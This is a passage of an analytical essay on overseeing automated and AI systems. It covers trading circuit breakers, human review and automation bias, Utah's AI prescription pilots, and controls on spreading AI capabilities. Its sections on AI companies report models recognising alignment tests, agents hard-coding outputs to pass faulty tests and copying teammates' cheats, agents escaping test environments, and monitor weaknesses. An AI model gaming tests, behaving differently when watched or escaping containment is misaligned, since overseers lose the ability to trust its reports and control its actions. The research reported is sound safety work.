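Since 2011, a federal rule had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and excessive exposure. Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and judged them sufficient without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether other systems could also send bad orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle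 SEC charges in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

Financial exchanges already had a better safeguard, an automatic pause in trading. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. According to the regulators' joint report, prices began to recover after an automatic pause stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds.

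Regulators then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. A version introduced in 2013 stops trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. Separate breakers halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, which happened four times in March 2020.

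A circuit breaker pauses trading automatically at a numerical threshold, so nobody has to find the cause first. But pauses can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, breakers paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made some funds harder to price because the shares they held weren't trading. The breakers in place in 2012 didn't protect Knight because they responded to a share's price, not to one firm's losses. A firm can lose a lot of money by making millions of trades at slightly bad prices, so it also needs a limit on its own losses.

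Srivastava and Sah use their expected-loss formula to estimate what better controls would have saved Knight:

| Scenario | Chance of failure | Chance that failure causes harm | Maximum loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 0.98 | 0.90 | $500 million | about $440 million |
| Better oversight, with a five-minute halt | 0.98 | 0.15 | $500 million | about $74 million |
| Better testing | 0.10 | 0.90 | $500 million | $45 million |

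These figures depend on assumptions. Srivastava and Sah chose 0.90 and $500 million, then worked backwards from the actual loss to a 98% chance that the release would fail. A single failure can't establish that probability, and if 98% of Knight's releases had failed like this one, the firm would probably not have survived until 2012. The 0.15 and 0.10 are also assumed, and they determine which remedy looks better. If oversight reduced the chance of harm to 0.05, the expected loss would be about $25 million, making oversight better than testing.

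Halting trading after five minutes would mainly have reduced the loss. If Knight lost money at a steady rate, it would still have lost about $51 million by then. The SEC's more modest and more convincing conclusion is that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the release could have prevented the event.

### When a person approves every output

Institutions most often promise that a person will approve each output. This could stop a bad decision before it reaches anyone, but people often miss a machine's mistakes.

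In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had been trained to use AI. The sample was small, and real patients would have given the doctors more chances to notice an error.

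People can accept more of a system's errors when disagreeing with it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions if they had to correct the errors they flagged. A caseworker has a similar incentive to accept the software's answer if accepting it takes one click and overruling it requires a page of written reasons.

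AI advice can still improve results overall. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They did better with the advice, even though they abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong suggestion in 7% of cases.

Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer fixes more errors than she introduces. Suppose a caseworker corrects half of the software's errors but wrongly reverses 3% of its correct decisions. If the software is wrong in 20% of cases, her review reduces the error rate to 12.4%. If it is wrong in only 2%, her review raises the error rate to 3.9%. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. Combining people with AI tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the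 AI was better.

A reviewer can improve on even a very accurate system's decisions if she has information it lacks, for instance from phoning the claimant. She also needs time and authority. If she must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, which is too little to read a file. Her approval then doesn't help the claimant, but the agency can blame her when an error comes to light. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that human oversight is nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

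To find out whether its reviewers are really checking, an agency can add cases with known errors to their work and count how many they catch. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Some plans start with human approval and relax it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The app serves adults and chooses among preapproved skin treatments. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

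ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The app then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case that involves a side effect or that the app escalates. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the sampling as weekly. Weekly sampling would reveal a problem sooner, but the chance of finding an error depends on how many cases physicians review.

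If each case independently has a probability p of containing an error, the chance that at least one of n reviewed cases contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The figures in the table rest on the assumptions that each patient gets one prescription, the second stage ends with the 500th patient, and physicians recognise every error they see. The last column adds a 10% sample of 10,000 later prescriptions.

| How often the error occurs | Found within 100 patients | Found within 500 patients | Found after 1,000 sampled cases as well |
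|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 cases | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 1,000 cases | 10% | 39% | 78% |
| Once in 10,000 cases | 1% | 5% | 14% |

The stages are therefore good at revealing common errors but poor at revealing rare ones. If physicians recognised only half of the errors they saw, the chance of finding a one-in-1,000 error within 500 patients would fall from 39% to 22%. Even after finding such an error, physicians would miss most of the other instances, because the 10,000 later prescriptions would contain about ten, nine of them outside the sample.

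To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. These targets are less demanding than they sound. Nolla had already reported more than 96% agreement before the pilot. If the app seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients would be seriously harmed.

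This seems a reasonable risk for acne creams. Serious harm is unlikely, and patients who report a bad reaction will get a physician's attention whether or not the sample includes them. The plan is weaker against harm that patients don't notice, such as a wrong diagnosis that delays the right treatment.

Patients also keep a route to compensation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the app's outputs cause. A draft Utah bill would go further, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). It would count a clinician's review as meaningful only if the review covered "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reached the patient, so a general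 glance at a batch of prescriptions would not qualify.

The same approach needs more caution where mistakes are more dangerous. Utah's earlier pilot lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. Reviewing 1,250 cases gives a 71% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, but only a 12% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000. Reviewers could easily miss an error that affects a single rarely used drug.

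Doctronic was still in the first stage of Utah's pilot after five months, which suggests that the state does not loosen oversight automatically. By then, the software's decisions had broadly matched those of physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review.

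### After the system is gone

Switching a system off doesn't undo its effects. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes what can remain, including false records, weakened skills, procedures built around the old software and disputes over who was responsible.

False records can pass an error on to the next system. Suppose an agency withdraws a fraud detector that wrongly accused 400 people but leaves the accusations in their files. If it trains a replacement on those files, the new model will learn from 400 honest people labeled as fraudsters. To prevent this, the agency needs a log of every decision the old system influenced, so that staff can find and correct the wrong ones.

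Evidence of these after-effects is uneven. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's", but Frimpong concedes that nobody has shown whether the tool changed how recruiters later judged applicants. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much better documented. In 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The authorities had also removed children from affected families in more than 1,600 cases, although it is hard to know how many removals the false accusations caused.

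A plan to have staff take over when an AI system fails can itself fail if they have lost the skills to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, some before and some after four Polish clinics introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Still, an agency that plans to fall back on its caseworkers should have them decide some claims without the software every week, and check whether they are as accurate as they were before it was introduced.

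## AI agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies are institutions too, and they use their strongest systems on their own code and research, often before anyone outside can obtain them. Concerns about unchecked deployment and dangerous capabilities overlap here, because the institution that should check the deployment is also where the capability first appears.

### How much of the work AI does

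Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic estimates that Claude, with people supervising, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate is less certain because it depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

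Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but they show how much there is to check. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. Reading that much code at 400 lines an hour would take more than 11 hours, so software would have to do much of the checking.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the evidence. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and studied an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before,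 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public can't easily see the acceleration in released products either. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it becomes clear only when the data include unreleased models.

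Doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has two steps:

1. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total.
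2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where output depends on the square root of each, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour.

Cotra suggests that AI may be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, after allowing for other assumptions and for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. She calls this estimate very uncertain, though staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. Even if the speedup were only fivefold, a supervisor would have to follow a working week's research every day. Anthropic has written that current institutions rest on assumptions about oversight at human speed.

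Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. US agencies also decide for themselves whether their AI is "high-impact", but few of them let an outsider read their private records.

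### What would count as correct?

A hospital can check sepsis warnings against what happened to the patients, but a company whose AI agent rewrites its training software has to check how the agent produced the code as well as the code itself. An agent could write perfect code after opening files it had no permission to read, and the code would still pass an ordinary software test.

Misconduct of this kind is hard to predict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, then restored limited access. A small trial before wider use is a good way to check that a model is suited to the work it will do. But staff found these failures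 by running the model on real work, which is acceptable only if the first failures are minor.

Researchers can also simulate the work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. Such a simulation predicts a model's behaviour at work only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

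Suppose a model never breaks the rules on tasks it identifies as possible tests, and breaks them on 5% of other tasks. If it identifies 96% of 1,000 trials as possible tests, the testers will see about two violations, a rate of 0.2%. If it identifies only 10% of its real work that way, the rate there will be 4.5%, more than 20 times as high. A model may behave the same whether or not it identifies a task as a possible test, but the testers can't learn that from the test results alone.

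More realistic tests partly address this problem. AI Brief (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 1.3 million real conversations to simulate how its models would behave after release. Models were less likely to recognise these simulations as tests, and the predicted rates of behaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5. Past conversations are less useful for predicting how a model will behave on work that no model has done before, and much of what a research company wants from a new model is work of this kind.

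### Cheating that spreads

Companies also run agents in teams, and an agent that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong. For example, a test might expect a function that adds two numbers to return 5 for 2 + 2, so correct code would fail. An agent could pass by writing code that returned 5 for those particular inputs, but the instructions forbade this. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, which usually marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't.

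| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so they aren't strictly comparable, but accepted cheats had a large effect. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. An honest teammate's warning worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% when it had been marked as accepted.

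Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Where honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, each agent worked on two problems in one conversation. When the record for the earlier problem showed an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on the later one, compared with 32% when the record was empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

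A company can't use these rates to estimate how often its own agents cheat, because most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, Vaid usually planted the first cheat, and every problem had a faulty test. The experiments are stronger evidence against testing agents one at a time. Anderson draws the same lesson from real cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating that spread through a shared library of accepted proofs.

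Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. This would help in any office that uses agents, since a bad result in a shared record can mislead every agent that reads it.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI first slowed down in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after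 a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

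Knight Capital would have lost only about $6 million in 35 seconds at its average rate of loss in 2012. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, so the damage also depends on how quickly the company notices the problem. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

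OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge in ways that make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

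Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do about a fifth more work on the same chips.

### The research exemption

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

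Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover a company's internal testing of AI agents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but a company could argue that it never intended to use its agent outside the laboratory. It would be harder to describe an agent as research if it writes production code every day. If the lawyers are right, a company would have fewer duties under the Act while testing a model than after releasing it, even though it knows less about the model during testing.

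### Deployment or capability?

Kapoor and Narayanan see such incidents mainly as security failures. In their view, an AI company resembles Knight Capital, which gave a system too much access, tested it too little and noticed the problem too late. If they are right, incidents should be most common where controls are weakest, and should become rarer at companies that improve their controls, even as their models become more capable. Vaid's experiments fit this prediction well, because altering a label or a sentence, without changing the models, was enough to change what most of the agents did.

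People who worry more about capabilities can point out that a weaker model with the same access would have done little harm, and that OpenAI slowed down in August partly because of what an unreleased model might be able to do. If they are right, each generation of models should cause more serious incidents under the same controls, and new kinds of failure should keep appearing even at careful companies. The failures that OpenAI's tests missed in July fit this prediction.

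OpenAI's three stages help separate the two explanations. When a model causes harm in daily use by staff, someone chose to deploy it, and a better check beforehand might have prevented the harm. But a review before deployment, or a power to stop releases, comes too late if the model escapes during training or testing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that OpenAI's board safety committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, and has formally asked for two delays. People who blame poor checking can extend their claim to cover containment during training, since a company can also check or neglect that. But they would then be talking about control over development, which is where the other side wanted control to begin.

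Neither explanation accounts well for one of Vaid's results. Claude Opus 5.5, a highly capable model, saw the same accepted cheats as the other models and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, so a model's training may matter as well as its capabilities and how closely people monitor it.

Public disclosures aren't enough to determine which prediction is right. If better controls cut the rate of incidents by 90% while companies gave agents ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents would stay the same. Companies would need to publish the number of incidents per million agent tasks, along with each incident's severity, the model involved and the controls in force at the time.

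## Can the spread of capabilities be slowed while institutions adapt?

The controls inside AI companies also affect how long everyone else has to prepare. If a hospital needs two years to repair its network, and attackers get a powerful hacking model in three months, the hospital is exposed for 21 months. Nonproliferation is meant to shorten that period by delaying the attackers' access to the model. Resilience, the capacity of an institution or society to absorb harm and recover, depends on what the hospital does in the meantime and how well it copes if an attack succeeds.

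### The tools and their gaps

Governments and developers have five main tools for slowing the spread of capabilities.

| Tool | How it helps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Fewer countries can build the computing clusters that frontier models need | Small clusters, smuggled chips and models that already exist |
| Secured model weights | Thieves find it harder to copy a private model | Rivals who train their own |
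| Staged release | Defenders get a new model before the public does | Another developer may release an equally capable model |
| Limits on open-weight models | The developer can still withdraw a model or block a user | Copies that people already have, and developers in other countries |
| Legal duties on developers | Officials learn about dangerous capabilities sooner | Disclosure doesn't stop anyone from obtaining a model |

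Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments can control advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium, because chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make. Officials could record each sale and check where the chips end up, and built-in software could stop a chip from working outside approved places. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that rival superpowers have cooperated before to keep weapons of mass destruction from other actors.

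In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected technology companies and maintainers of important software early access to Claude Mythos, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. This staged release required no new law, but the approach depends on every developer with such a model also delaying wider release.

American state laws mostly make developers disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 15 days to report critical safety incidents. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

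The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

### Why old capabilities are hard to contain

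Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why these tools suit some purposes better than others. She distinguishes the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any time, from a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. Training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which few organisations can assemble. But once somebody has reached a given level of capability, better methods and cheaper chips quickly reduce the cost of reaching it again.

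Suppose a model that can help a novice attack a power grid costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls sixfold every year. After three years, matching it costs about $460,000. A terrorist group needs only a model as good as the best one from three years earlier. Toner says that something that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

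She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Control would become more invasive and less effective as inspectors went from watching enrichment plants to watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue similarly in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. This seems too strong for the frontier, where chips are a bottleneck. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner rejected the argument that China would supply the United Arab Emirates with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips if the United States refused, agreeing with her interviewer that China could not make them. But she thinks export controls are useless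 for stopping someone from putting eight processors in a basement.

The length of the delay depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed models on an index of many benchmarks. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at no more than a few months in 2026.

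An average across benchmarks is only a rough guide to the time defenders have. An open-weight model may match a closed one on short questions long before it can carry out an attack with many steps. Defenders also have longer if a developer gives them access before public release, since the time is counted from that release. But they may have no time left to prepare for attacks that older models can already carry out.

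### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is dangerous to rely on a barrier that can fail all at once, for example if somebody leaks a model's weights or an adversary learns to train its own model. A society that had counted on keeping the model secret might then have few other defences. Defences such as better hospital networks would still be useful after a leak.

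They also worry about a few companies controlling all capable models. Many products would then rely on the same model, and an attacker who found a weakness in it could exploit them all, as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that some safety research requires. The argument about research is stronger than the one about shared weaknesses, because thousands of products could also adopt the same popular open-weight model.

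Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that weak controls will lead to demands for stronger ones. If export controls and licences delay the spread of capabilities by only a few months, a government that wants several years may have to restrict open-weight models, ordinary paid access and perhaps even the movement of researchers. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This history is a good warning about overreach, but it is weaker evidence about a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, because encryption mainly protects people.

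They accept some delays. They call chip controls a modest intervention, and say that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders more time if done well. They mainly object to relying on restrictions, particularly when officials impose them through emergency powers and the burden falls on companies that haven't harmed anyone.

Their 2025 essay sorts resilience policies into four groups:

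- Protecting institutions that help a society cope with any shock, such as a free press.
- Building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and funding research on AI risks.
- Preparing for particular harms through early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better technical defences.
- Spreading AI more widely through competition and open-weight releases, so that defenders have it too.

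The first three would be useful whether or not AI becomes extremely powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously. Someone who shares Christiano's fear of an AI takeover could therefore accept most of their programme and still oppose open releases.

Restricting how far an AI capability spreads and adapting to it can work together. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability at a given level of spread. They think restrictions block good uses along with bad ones and become less feasible as more developers appear, so they want societies to adapt as well.

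The biggest weakness of resilience is that so many people have to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, at which the US government has a poor record. Officials can restrict a few AI companies much more easily than they can repair thousands of school networks. Relying on resilience alone is therefore risky, though this doesn't make restrictions the better policy.

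### What a few months can buy

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can use the best models to find flaws, help infrastructure operators change their security practices, and plan how to recover from a large attack.

There are two ways to give institutions more time to adapt before a capability spreads. Developers can delay the spread of a capability by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also forecast the capability earlier, so that preparation begins before any model has it.

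The value of extra months depends on how fast institutions use them. Suppose many organisations share a weakness, and half of those still exposed fix it in each period. The table shows how many have fixed it by the time attackers get the capability.

| Time for half of exposed organisations to fix it | Safe after 3 months | Safe after 6 months | Safe after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 65% | 88% | 98% |
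| 6 months | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 24 months | 8% | 16% | 29% |

If it takes six months for half of organisations to complete repairs, extending the buffer from three months to six protects another 21% of organisations. If it takes two years, the same extension protects only another 8%. Cutting that repair time from two years to two months would protect more than half of all organisations without extending the buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore right that delay achieves little by itself, but a three-month delay is well worth having if institutions are working quickly.

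Biological defences are often slower to build. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. A few extra months could help with stockpiling masks but would help much less with developing a universal flu vaccine.

Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed. She is pessimistic about a world in which AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also doesn't apply the argument to loss of control, because people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

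She also reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to block the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely. But they call this a temporary measure, so their position is closer to hers than she suggests.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software makers then released security updates at record rates. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

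Two months later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches may involve AI, but the reports don't establish how many. One attack on a shared supplier can also lead several organisations to report breaches.

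On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The title follows a US government policy of calling AI "super intelligence". *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the federal cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, including some on state and local governments.

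JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an earlier FBI alert about ARTEX, free software that directs a language model through the steps of a break-in. Security teams use this kind of tool to test their own networks, but many attackers used ARTEX too. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and ARTEX let people with little technical skill attack several targets at once. Attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

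ARTEX's developer removed the original code from GitHub in October, after reports of its misuse. The program kept spreading through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. This is good evidence that a developer can't recall a dangerous tool once others have it, even though ARTEX is a program for directing models and not a model itself.

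The NCSC's explanation offers some support to both sides. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes its officials as saying that attackers had become faster and more persistent at low cost by combining such tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's computers. But the officials also said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen.

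People who fear proliferation can point out that the attacks did not depend on a hospital or agency adopting AI, and that cheap models let attackers strike more often. People who favour resilience can cite *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), which reports that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker couldn't already get.

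Both statements can be true because one is about why attacks increased and the other is about how to stop them. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 organisations have a basic weakness. Attackers used to have time to try 500 organisations a month, and got into 100. With AI they try all 10,000 and get into 2,000. The organisations are no weaker than before, so the spread of AI caused the increase. But if 95% of the weak ones fixed the problem, break-ins would fall back to 100 a month.

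It is less clear that new restrictions would have prevented these attacks. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that many attackers used older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. He mentioned DeepSeek, whose Chinese developer would not have been subject to an American ban on open-weight releases. In one case, an attacker gave a model very simple instructions to break into an Argentine healthcare organisation, and it found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes. Restrictions on illegal resellers might have helped more, since the companies that run the models they resell can block accounts.

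The case for restrictions is stronger for future models that may be able to find new flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had planted no flaw. If open-weight models become equally reliable at finding new flaws, an institution that has fixed every known weakness could still be vulnerable. Keeping such models from attackers for a few months would give software makers time to find many of the same flaws first.

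The NCSC's reassurance also covers only the attacks it has seen. Current tools produce noticeable activity, such as rapid bursts of requests, which helps defenders detect them. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

### How quickly do institutions fix known weaknesses?

Hospitals have had trouble following practices that can prevent attacks, even with a free fix and a clear warning. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released an update for a serious flaw in Windows. The WannaCry worm began spreading through that flaw on 12 May, 59 days later. According to the National Audit Office, which audits public spending in Britain, the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. The health service's digital agency had told trusts in March and April to install the update. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

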